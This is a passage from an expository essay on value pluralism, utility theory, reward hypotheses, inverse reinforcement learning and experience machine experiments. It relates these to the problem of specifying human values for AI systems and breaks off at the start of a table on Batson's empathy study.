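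One objection is that the chooser may not know enough. If one career is better but she cannot tell which, a small pay rise will leave her just as unsure. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies with Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French forces or stay at home with his mother. Even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, the choice would still seem hard. Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers still attribute the difficulty to ignorance.

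The small improvement argument counts more against a common scale than against a common object of desire. People who want many things can still rank most of their options. For example, almost anyone would give up a trivial amount of privacy to save a life. Williams called it baseless to assume that two considerations must share an ingredient before anyone can weigh them against each other.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that, if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely, because a utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks every pair. But this conclusion requires both that values are plural and that some pairs of options have no ranking. The small improvement argument tries to establish the second claim.

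### Incomparable, on a par, or vague

Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive claim about how they compare overall is true. Reason can establish only that both are worth choosing. The person then simply chooses, as she might pick one of several identical tins of soup, although the careers differ and much more depends on the choice.

Chang thinks the careers are comparable in a fourth way besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity, or being "on a par". Mozart and Michelangelo seem to be on a par in creativity, because neither was more creative, but they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal.

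Chang argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable by imagining a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before. The series starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. Chang claims that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with the next sculptor up, and so on back to Michelangelo. Critics have objected to this argument, whose form resembles the reasoning that because pulling out one hair never makes a man bald, pulling out all of his hair wouldn't either.

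John Broome thinks vagueness also explains the case of the two careers. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. "Better than" may be vague in the same way. It would then be neither true nor false that the musical career is better, and an extra £1,000 could leave the comparison as unclear as before. Broome also argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle his argument relies on. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on the argument and describes a model that allows both.

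### What a system could do with a hard choice

Suppose an AI system has to accept one of the two job offers for someone before a deadline. If a choice is justified only when the option is at least as good as every alternative, and the careers are incomparable, the system cannot justify accepting either. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker rule, under which a choice is justified if no alternative is better. The system could then accept either offer, but it would have no reason to accept one rather than the other. Raz thought that people exercise their will in such choices, which suggests that the system should ask the person which offer to accept, if it can.

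Chang thinks that if the careers are on a par, either choice is justified, and people can give themselves a new reason to stick with one by committing to it. If the comparison is vague, it may be indeterminate which offer the system should accept. Its designers could set an arbitrary cut-off, much as the law sets an age of adulthood.

A system that treats both careers as acceptable could also make someone steadily worse off. It might move her from music to a slightly worse legal job, and later to a musical job slightly worse than her original one, although each move looks acceptable on its own. To prevent this, the system has to consider her earlier choices. Broome suggests that a person who chooses law over music has also chosen law over any worse musical career, so she should not later switch to one unless she rejects her earlier decision.

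Wang argues that current AI agents cannot recognise hard choices, because their designers build them to optimise. One common method multiplies the score for each objective by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the legal career scores 8 for income and 4 for artistic satisfaction, while the musical career scores 4 and 8. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, both total 6. If a small pay rise then lifts the legal career's income score to 8.2, its total becomes 6.1 and the system chooses law.

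Another method, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It would keep both careers, but it would also keep both options in some choices that nobody finds hard. In Wang's example, it would keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because only the second option provides cake.

Wang suggests using several scoring models with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when they rank the options differently. With weights of 0.4 for income and 0.6 for artistic satisfaction, music beats law by 6.4 to 5.6. With the weights reversed, law wins by the same margin. After the small pay rise, law scores 5.68 in the first model and 6.52 in the second, so the models still rank the careers differently, consistent with the small improvement argument. Law would win in both models only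 if its income score rose above 10. Wang has not tested the proposal, and someone would still have to decide which weights are acceptable. It would also be of little use in a self-driving car that had to hand every hard choice to its driver.

A choice alone does not show whether it was hard to make. A person who picks a holiday in Lisbon over one in Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have formed a preference only after much thought. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a related criticism of the comparisons that developers collect for alignment. These generally force people to prefer one option and do not let them answer that the two are incomparable. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most did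 not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. If the small improvement argument is sound, some of the preferences recorded in comparison data are arbitrary picks.

Sometimes a person can avoid a hard choice without weighing her values against each other. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under a mild condition, an agent can expect to gain from examining its values and options in more detail, because it may find an option that does well on every value. The would-be clarinettist might realise that what she loves is playing with other people, and that a law firm with short hours would leave her time for an orchestra. But more thought does not guarantee such an option for everyone, including Sartre's student, who could not be in two places at once.

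### The complexity-of-value thesis

Even if a system could handle hard choices, its designers would still have to tell it what people value. In his complexity-of-value thesis, Yudkowsky argues that this would take a great deal of information. If an AI had to act well without learning anything more from people, he argues, its goal could not be short. He measures length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses will almost always have to contain the results.

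To illustrate the thesis, Yudkowsky imagines designers trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. The designers reply that they want people to have real relationships, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each explanation contains something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky adds that value is fragile, in that a specification missing one important part might achieve almost nothing.

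He contrasts this with learning facts. Natural selection made people good at finding fruit trees and noticing dangerous snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out how planets move. He thinks this was possible because good reasoning about facts has a simple core, such as preferring simpler hypotheses that fit the evidence. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well in familiar situations may still behave badly in new ones.

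Yudkowsky also argues that we should expect human values to be complex because very few long strings have a short description. There are 2^8000 strings of 1,000 bytes but only 2^7920 of 990 bytes, so at most one in 2^80 of the longer strings could have a description of exactly 990 bytes. This applies to strings chosen at random, and human values were not, so the argument also needs a reason to think that the process that produced them left no simple pattern.

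### One cause and many desires

Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms to survive and reproduce. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains why this single pressure produced many different drives. An animal that had to discover which berries were poisonous by eating them would often die, whereas one that spits out anything bitter will usually survive without knowing about poison. Heylighen calls such a mechanism a "vicarious selector", because it rejects a harmful action before natural selection can eliminate the animal.

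Each selector is imperfect; for example, some poisonous fruit tastes sweet. Evolution added other selectors, such as pain, fear, curiosity and attachment, and learned associations and social norms supplement them in humans. Heylighen argues that these selectors operate partly independently and never combine into a single measure of value. People therefore want sweetness, company and safety, but they don't necessarily want to reproduce, and many use contraception to avoid it. If this is right, human desires have a common cause but are not all desires for the same thing.

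Yudkowsky notes that a common cause might still provide a short specification in principle. A simple program could re-run evolutionary histories until it found a species with roughly human values. But it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power, and it would create and discard billions of intelligent species. He therefore limits his thesis to methods that are feasible and acceptable.

Heylighen agrees that nobody could write down human values in full, partly because people are unaware of most of their own. But he is more optimistic about AI than Yudkowsky, because he thinks language models absorb many human values from their training text. This is compatible with the complexity-of-value thesis, which concerns a goal that designers write without further human data. His argument leaves open how faithfully a model learns those values and whether they guide what it does.

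Some people reject this evolutionary account and argue that people learn almost all their desires from a few basic rewards and pains, through something like Schroeder's reward learning. On this view, most adults want acceptance because rejection leads to trouble in nearly every society, not because they were born wanting it. Supporters argue that the human genome, with about 3 billion base pairs, is far too small to specify the trillions of connections in a brain.

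That argument shows that genes cannot specify every connection, but it leaves open whether they can specify some desires. Specifying an aversion to bitter tastes takes much less information than specifying a complete wiring plan. Such learning also has to start from some desires, and if these are for food, warmth and touch, there are already several.

Neither account gives desires a common object. If people are born with the desires on Frankena's list, they should have them even in very different surroundings. But if people learn these desires from what their surroundings reward, a technology that changed those rewards could change what people want.

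### What a monist can still say

Spencer Greenberg and Ace use evolution to argue against people who say they value only the total happiness of all conscious beings. They think a brain with only this concern would have been outcompeted long ago, and that even committed utilitarians care about their own families and truth. Their argument is about what people's brains value, and they treat what is objectively valuable as a separate question.

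A monist can accept the whole argument. One hedonist who responded to the essay agreed that people have preferences that conflict with their happiness but called those preferences irrational. If a woman wants to sit and count blades of grass even though it does not make her happy, he wrote, her friends should try to persuade her to see a film she would enjoy. A hedonist about well-being who gives up psychological hedonism in this way does not need Mill's claim that everything people want for itself is part of their happiness.

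Monists also claim that their view explains more. A pluralist who lists friendship, knowledge and freedom still has to say what makes these things valuable, while a hedonist can answer that they all bring pleasure. The philosopher Patricia Marino replies that a simpler explanation is no better if it is false, and that if there are several values, the true explanation will include several.

Some monists say instead that things are valuable because people desire them. A hot bath and a doughnut would then have nothing in common except that someone wants them. This fits the variety of human desires well, but people also want things that are bad for them, and want some things only by mistake. A monist who excludes those desires has to say on what grounds, and Griffin recognised that the grounds may be further values.

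If what people want is distinct from what is good for them, evidence that people want many things does not refute monism, the view that there is one ultimate good. For the same reason, finding out what people want would not be enough to identify that good. An engineer who built a system to pursue it would need other evidence for it, and would have to decide what the system should do when people wanted something else.

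## What utility theory proves about one person's desires

The small improvement argument suggests that people cannot rank some pairs of options. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what follows if a person can rank all options, including gambles. Their theorem shows when one person's desires fit on a common scale, and it is a major reason engineers represent what people want with a single number.

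### Four axioms and a number

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery with one prize. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains the four conditions, or axioms, that a person's preferences must meet.

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
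- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, she is indifferent between B and some lottery over A and C.

The theorem states that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if a utility function represents them. This function gives each outcome a number, and the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities.

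Suppose Leila would rather spend Saturday evening with friends than go to a concert, and would rather go to the concert than stay in. We can give the evening with friends a utility of 1 and the evening at home a utility of 0. If she likes the concert exactly as much as a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of seeing friends and a 40 per cent chance of staying in, the concert's utility must be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. We can then predict that she will give up the concert for a 70 per cent chance of seeing her friends, because 0.7 is more than 0.6, but not for a 50 per cent chance.

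Multiplying all three utilities by 20 gives 20, 12 and 0. The 70 per cent chance is then worth 14, the concert 12 and the 50 per cent chance 10, so Leila makes the same choices as before. Adding 5 to each of these utilities doesn't change her choices either. The utilities become 25, 17 and 5, the two lotteries are worth 19 and 15, and the concert still falls between them.

The three scales have only this in common, that the concert is 60 per cent of the way up from staying in to seeing friends. This does not make the concert 60 per cent as good as seeing friends, because on the last scale its number is 68 per cent of the friends' number. Even the shared 60 per cent describes the gambles Leila accepts, not how much she enjoys each evening. A more cautious woman who enjoyed each evening just as much might insist on an 80 per cent chance of seeing her friends before she gave up the concert,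 and the concert's utility for her would be 0.8.

Leila may want company from her friends, music from the concert and quiet from an evening at home. Her utilities show how she ranks these evenings, but they don't identify anything the evenings have in common. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that utility represents only the "mere preferability" of an option and leaves out the reasons for it. An assistant that knew Leila's three utilities could not tell from them what she would think of a pottery class. It also could not compare her utilities with her neighbour's, because the choice between 1 and 20 for the top of her scale was arbitrary. That matters for theorems about groups, such as Arrow's and Harsanyi's.

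### When a person has no ranking

Completeness requires Leila to have a view about how any two options compare, though she may be indifferent between them, as she might be between an apple and a banana. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted this axiom. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes their remark that it is "very dubious" whether the axiom is an appropriate idealisation. The mathematician Robert Aumann, who in 1962 published the first systematic treatment of the theory without completeness, found the axiom hard to accept even as a standard for how people should choose.

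Aumann showed that a single utility function can still match every preference the person has. But the function also ranks pairs she does not rank, so nobody could recover her actual preferences from it. In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok replaced the single function with a set of them. The person prefers one option to another only when the functions in the set agree. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) compares this to unanimity among several people, each of whom has complete preferences.

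Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a man who can stay in a democratic country where he is at severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose one utility function gives staying 7 and leaving 4, while another gives staying 4 and leaving 7. The functions rank the options in opposite orders, so he has no preference between them. If a small grant raises the value of staying by 1 on both, both rank staying with the grant above staying without it, but they still rank staying and leaving in opposite orders, which is the pattern in the small improvement argument. An assistant that knew both functions could therefore advise him to take the grant if he stayed, but couldn't tell him whether to stay.

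Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two empirical studies, from 2019 and 2023, as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete. They conclude that a utility function at best approximates a person's preferences.

### Choices that no utility function fits

People also break the other axioms. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example in 1953. In a common version, people first choose between £1 million for certain and a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of £1 million and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million. Many take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of £5 million in the second.

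No utility function fits both answers. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first answer implies that 0.11 times the utility of £1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of £5 million, and the second implies the reverse. The two answers together violate independence because the choices differ only in the outcome of an 89 per cent chance that both options share. That outcome is £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

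Some people defend these answers when they see the conflict. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied such reactions in 1974. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) reports that participants in that study disagreed about which answers were rational, and that some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

People's choices also depend on how the options are described, an effect known as framing. In an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people preferred a programme that was certain to save 200 of 600 patients over one with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the researchers instead said that 400 patients would die under the first programme, most people preferred the gamble. The outcomes were identical, so no ranking of outcomes can explain the reversal. An assistant that asked such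 a question would influence the answer by how it phrased the options.

The theorem applies only if a person's preferences satisfy its axioms, so these findings do not refute it. Bowling and colleagues argue that people can state a goal rationally even if they pursue it badly. This argument is reasonable for someone who wants to finish a marathon but trains too little. It is less convincing for framing effects, where people's statements of what they want are inconsistent.

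### One reward for every goal

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each step, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of one such number. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

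Bowling and colleagues define a goal precisely, as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of everything a system observes and does. If the preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a suitable reward always exists, because the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on the whole history, so a system with limited memory might be unable to compute it.

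For the reward to depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also meet a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same event before each of two possible futures multiplies the difference in utility between them by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends on the event but not on the futures. The utility of a history that begins with event t and continues with h is then r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the event and u(h) is the utility of the rest.

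An ordinary desire, such as wanting to keep a promise, can break this axiom. On a free Sunday, a man would rather go to the gym than visit his aunt, but if he promised on Thursday to visit her, he prefers the visit. Adding the promise before both futures reverses his preference between them, which no factor between 0 and 1 can do. Designers can avoid this problem by including "has promised to visit" in the description of Sunday, so that a visit after a promise counts as a different event from a visit without one. However, they have to know in advance which parts of the past matter to him.

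The original four axioms are still necessary. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means excluding incomparable and incommensurable goals. A reward cannot represent the emigrant who cannot rank freedom and security.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers a case where continuity fails: an outcome so bad that no probability of it, however small, is acceptable for any ordinary benefit. The mathematician Melvin Hausner had shown in 1954 that, without continuity, each outcome needs a list of numbers instead of one. The lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to decisions made step by step. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to take a safer route, but when two routes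 are equally safe, it takes the one with the higher reward.

Lists of this kind suit designers who want an absolute safety rule, but they describe most people's desires poorly. Driving to a concert slightly raises Leila's risk of a fatal accident, and she goes anyway. A system that put her safety strictly first would keep her at home whenever going out was even slightly riskier.

Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose a self-driving taxi must earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy on average. One route earns £5 and uses 10 units, and another earns £8 and uses 12, so only the first is allowed. Then suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi drives. Average energy use falls to 5 units for the first route and 6 for the second, so both are allowed, and the second earns more. The preference has reversed even though the same coin toss applies to both routes,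 which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example to show that goals with such limits can break both independence and continuity. The taxi's owner need not be confused, since limiting average energy use is sensible for a fleet that makes thousands of trips.

### What a weighted sum can miss

A designer who combines several values in a weighted sum, as in the comparison of the two careers, assumes much more than the existence of a utility function.

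Suppose the overworked mother is choosing between three plans for the weekend, each scored from 0 to 10 for time with her father and for progress on her report. Spending the whole weekend with him scores (10, 0), and spending it all on the report scores (0, 10). Dividing the weekend scores (4, 4), because she loses some hours to travelling.

If time with her father has weight w and the report has weight 1 − w, the three plans total 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. With equal weights, the totals are 5, 5 and 4, and with any other weights, one of the first two plans scores more than 5. No choice of weights therefore selects the divided weekend, even if that is what she wants. If the divided weekend scored (6, 6), equal weights would select it.

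*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general limit of weighted sums and adds that a high score on one value can hide a serious failure on another. With equal weights, for example, an answer that scores 10 for helpfulness and −3 for safety averages 3.5 and beats an answer that scores 3 on both.

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the mother should toss a coin between the first two plans. This gives her (5, 5) on average, which is better than (4, 4) on both values. The reply is good if she faces many similar weekends and cares only about the totals. Over ten weekends, she gets (50, 50) by alternating between her father and the report, compared with (40, 40) by dividing every weekend.

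The coin toss doesn't help if her father goes into hospital on Monday and the report is due the same day. She will get either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never (5, 5), and she wants some of each this weekend. Her utility might be the lower of the two scores. The divided weekend is then worth 4, while each of the other plans, and a coin toss between them, is worth 0. Such preferences satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The example therefore counts against adding up scores, but leaves open whether one number can represent what she wants.

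Disputes about reward sometimes blur this distinction. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) responds to a claim by Silver, Sutton and colleagues that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", among other goals. A single reward can also represent combinations that are not weighted sums, but designers have to find the right formula. Few people could write down the formula for their own desires.

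### What behaviour leaves open

Designers can try to infer desires from what people do instead of asking for a formula. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring the reward a person seems to be pursuing. It is related to the older idea of revealed preference in economics.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer cannot work out what a person wants from her behaviour alone. They explain her behaviour using a reward, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which describes how she turns wants into actions, including her mistakes. Any reward can be paired with some planner that would produce exactly the same actions.

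A man who watches television until two every morning may want television more than sleep, and choose perfectly. He may want to sleep but have poor self-control, or want nothing and act from habit. He may even hate television and always do the opposite of what would satisfy his desires. Watching him for more nights will not show which is true, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the observer can already predict everything he will do in every situation. An assistant could therefore do him great harm, since whatever it does, some reward consistent with his behaviour would make its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

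Scientists usually choose the simplest of rival explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Yudkowsky does for values. "He wants to do exactly what he does" takes hardly any more code than a description of his behaviour. Armstrong said in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational". A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

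Critics have replied that, by the same argument, physicists could not discover laws of nature, because a "law" that merely lists every event also fits the evidence. They add that a realistic explanation could be complicated and still be the simplest one available. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their case as a conjecture, but their argument about reversed desires does not depend on it. Whatever the right explanation is, reversing both the reward and the planner gives a barely longer program that produces the same behaviour. An assistant trying to help the man would need to tell the two explanations apart, even though both predict the same bedtime.

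Observers therefore need assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People rely on them all the time. Most of us would say that the man has trouble going to bed. We often agree in such judgements, which suggests that we share some assumptions. Asking him would help, but his answer is also behaviour, and we have to assume that he is honest and knows what he wants. Brain recordings would also require an assumption about which signals correspond to wanting.

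Economists have long known that choices alone do not reveal what people want, what they believe and how much they care about the future (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Knowing one of these makes it easier to infer another. For example, a tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so her choice of serve can reveal what she believes about her opponent.

The most common assumption in machine learning is that people make random mistakes and choose better options more often than worse ones. This assumption fails when the mistakes are systematic. If the man stays up every night against his own wishes, a system using it will infer that he prefers staying up. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far a person's behaviour can differ from the standard models before those models lead to false conclusions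 about what the person wants.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. On this view, many apparent errors are shortcuts, and an observer should give more weight to decisions people thought about for longer. The man's decision on Sunday to go to bed at eleven that week would count for more than his midnight choice to watch another episode. This assumption could rule out the theory that he hates television and always acts against his desires. It is still a normative assumption, so it answers Armstrong and Mindermann by supplying what they said was missing.

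An observer can also intervene. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a person who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. For example, two cafés might serve good meals 80 and 40 per cent of the time, and a customer might mistake half of the bad meals for good ones. To him, the cafés would seem to serve good meals 90 and 70 per cent of the time. He would choose exactly as an unbiased customer with the same initial beliefs would if those were the true rates, so an observer who sees only his choices could never tell the two customers apart.

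The observer may do better when a customer has confirmation bias and explains away bad meals at a café he already trusts. If the observer arranges a long enough run of bad meals there, an unbiased customer will stop coming, but the biased one will keep returning. Biechy and colleagues prove that this test works if the customer's initial trust is strong enough, and support the result with simulations. The test can fail when the bias is fixed, because a customer who overlooks some good meals but recognises every bad one reacts to the bad run just as an unbiased customer would. To use the test, an assistant would have to arrange several bad meals for the person it was meant to help.

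## Laboratory experiments on pleasure, motive and value

Different desires can lead to the same behavior, so observation alone cannot show which one moved a person. An experimenter can sometimes find out by offering people a choice where rival theories of desire predict different answers. The best-known of these choices began as a thought experiment.

### The experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, described a device that could give people any experience they wanted. Neuropsychologists would stimulate a woman's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick asked whether she should plug in for life, and he expected most people to refuse. If they would, psychological hedonism seems to be false:

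1. The machine would give a person more pleasure than her ordinary life.
2. Someone who ultimately wanted only pleasure would therefore plug in.
3. Most people would not plug in.
4. Therefore most people ultimately want something besides pleasure.

Philosophers have more often used the experience machine against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure is good for people. That argument needs a further step, because people can want contact with reality without it being good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* suggests that this step works best as an inference to the best explanation, which is that so many people care about contact with reality because it is good for them.

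In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy. Sixty-six of them (84 per cent) chose reality, but many of their written reasons had little to do with reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused ignored some condition of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Some cited responsibilities to other people. Another 9 per cent disliked the prospect of coming out every two years to choose their next set of experiences, as Nozick's original version required.

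Nozick tried to exclude some of these reasons in a 1989 version, in which friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy supply the machines, everyone else may use one too, and users forget that they ever plugged in. But people do not always disregard a consideration when told to, and training in philosophy seems to help little. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39 per cent of the other participants who did, gave reasons that broke the scenario's rules or added something to the story.

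A hedonist can also say that people refuse because the thought of plugging in distresses them. Some people put off going to the dentist for the same reason, even though they would suffer less overall if they went. This may explain some refusals, but nobody has measured how many.

### Starting inside the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard suspected that people refuse to plug into an experience machine because they are attached to the lives they already have. In 2010 he reversed the question. He asked people to imagine learning that their brains had been plugged into such a machine by mistake and that their whole lives so far had been a computer program. He then asked whether they would like to be unplugged.

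De Brigard gave different versions of this story to groups of 24 students who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had never studied philosophy. When the story gave no details of their real lives, 54 per cent chose to return to reality. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, only 13 per cent did. When they were really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, 50 per cent did.

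The Monaco result is the most revealing of the three. Someone who values reality should leave the machine, and so should someone who wants only pleasure, if life as a rich artist would be more enjoyable, yet half of the students stayed. De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for keeping things as they are. The bias is well established in other settings. *Revisiting status quo bias* repeated four classic tests with more than 600 Americans and found strong support in three. In the chapter *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk, and notes that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in simulated experiences.

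De Brigard's groups were so small that if 12 of 24 students chose an option, the true proportion among similar students could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. He never gave Nozick's original question to his own students, so comparing his results with Weijers's 84 per cent means comparing two different groups of people. The reversal also does not remove status quo bias, since people who are used to the machine have the same reason to stay in it.

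Weijers therefore tried to write a story that favoured neither side. In it, a stranger called Boris has just learned that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. Participants had to say what was best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and society. About 55 per cent of 77 students chose the machine, compared with 16 per cent in Nozick's version.

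Only part of this shift came from neutralising the status quo. In a later conference talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 of the 40 percentage points to removing irrelevant factors, 12 to deciding for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to giving Boris a past divided equally between the machine and reality. The evidence for this last effect is not strong. In a 2011 version of the experiment, 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when he had a divided past and 48 per cent of 93 students chose it when he did not, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Weijers concluded that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter to well-being.

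### When both lives are equally pleasant

Boris would have had far more fun in the machine, so someone might think that reality is good for him in itself and still recommend the machine for the extra pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, removed this difference by rewriting the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 said that he should choose reality. Most of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

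The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection. Only one of the 73 participants wrote that the choice made no difference, and people who thought so should have split about evenly between the two boxes. A better objection is that Boris lost no pleasure if participants chose reality for him. A participant who is fairly sure that only pleasure matters might still choose reality in case that view is wrong. The experiment therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

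In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven came closer to separating dislike of the unreal from attachment to the status quo. They compared the machine with an imaginary pill that makes people feel wonderful but leaves their perception of the world unchanged. Taking the pill would also transform someone's life, so status quo bias should count against both options, but 53 per cent accepted the pill and only 29 per cent accepted the machine. This suggests that some people refuse the machine because it cuts them off from the world. The difference may also partly reflect how strange the machine seems, since people are used to taking pills but not to floating in a tank.

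People in the machine may miss particular people more than reality itself. In 2018, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them better experiences, including the company of enhanced versions of their favourite people. Forty-two per cent said that they should. He then told another 101 people that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again, whether they plugged in or not. In this group, 68 per cent said that they should accept, although the machine was no more real than before.

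This finding also suggests another interpretation of De Brigard's results. By leaving the machine, his students would have lost everyone they knew, even if those people were simulations. Basil Smith tested a wider range of people in two countries with a version that emphasised having to start life again outside, and 71 per cent of them stayed in the machine. A woman who refuses to leave her husband and children for Monaco may be acting out of love for them rather than a mistaken aversion to change.

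In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino studied the same issue by having participants choose for other people whose beliefs differed from the facts. Of the participants, 42 per cent treated only the facts as relevant to the other person's welfare, 22 per cent only the person's beliefs, and 29 per cent both. If people disagree this much about what is good for others, a system that served only its users' experiences, or only their actual situations, would go against the judgement of many of them.

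Status quo bias helps the hedonist about well-being more than the psychological hedonist. If people refuse the machine because of a bias, their refusal is poor evidence that reality is good for them. But someone who keeps her present life when the machine would give her more pleasure is still not pursuing only pleasure. To explain her choice, the psychological hedonist has to say that she misjudges which life would feel better, or that she is avoiding the distress of the decision itself.

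### Helping when it is easy to leave

Nobody has had to decide whether to enter a real experience machine, and Smith argued that people answering a questionnaire cannot put themselves in that position. The American psychologist Daniel Batson studied a decision that his participants believed was real. He wanted to know whether people who feel empathy help others for the others' sake or to feel better themselves.

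In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson and colleagues had 44 female students each watch a video of a young woman called Elaine appearing to receive electric shocks. The students thought the video was live and the shocks were real, but it was a recording of an actor. After two rounds of shocks, Elaine said they were unusually distressing for her because of a childhood accident with an electric fence. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would be willing to take Elaine's place.

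To raise or lower empathy, the researchers gave each student a questionnaire, supposedly filled in by Elaine, that made her interests and values look either similar to the student's own or very different. To vary the ease of escape, they told some students that they could leave after the second round and others that they would have to watch all the remaining rounds.

A person who helps only to end her own distress should choose the easiest way to end it, so she should leave if she can, however much Elaine's suffering upsets her. Someone who wants Elaine's suffering to stop gains nothing by leaving, because it would continue. Easy escape should therefore reduce helping in both groups if egoism is true, but only when empathy is low if Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is true. The proportions who offered to take the shocks were as follows, with 11 students in each condition.

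| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
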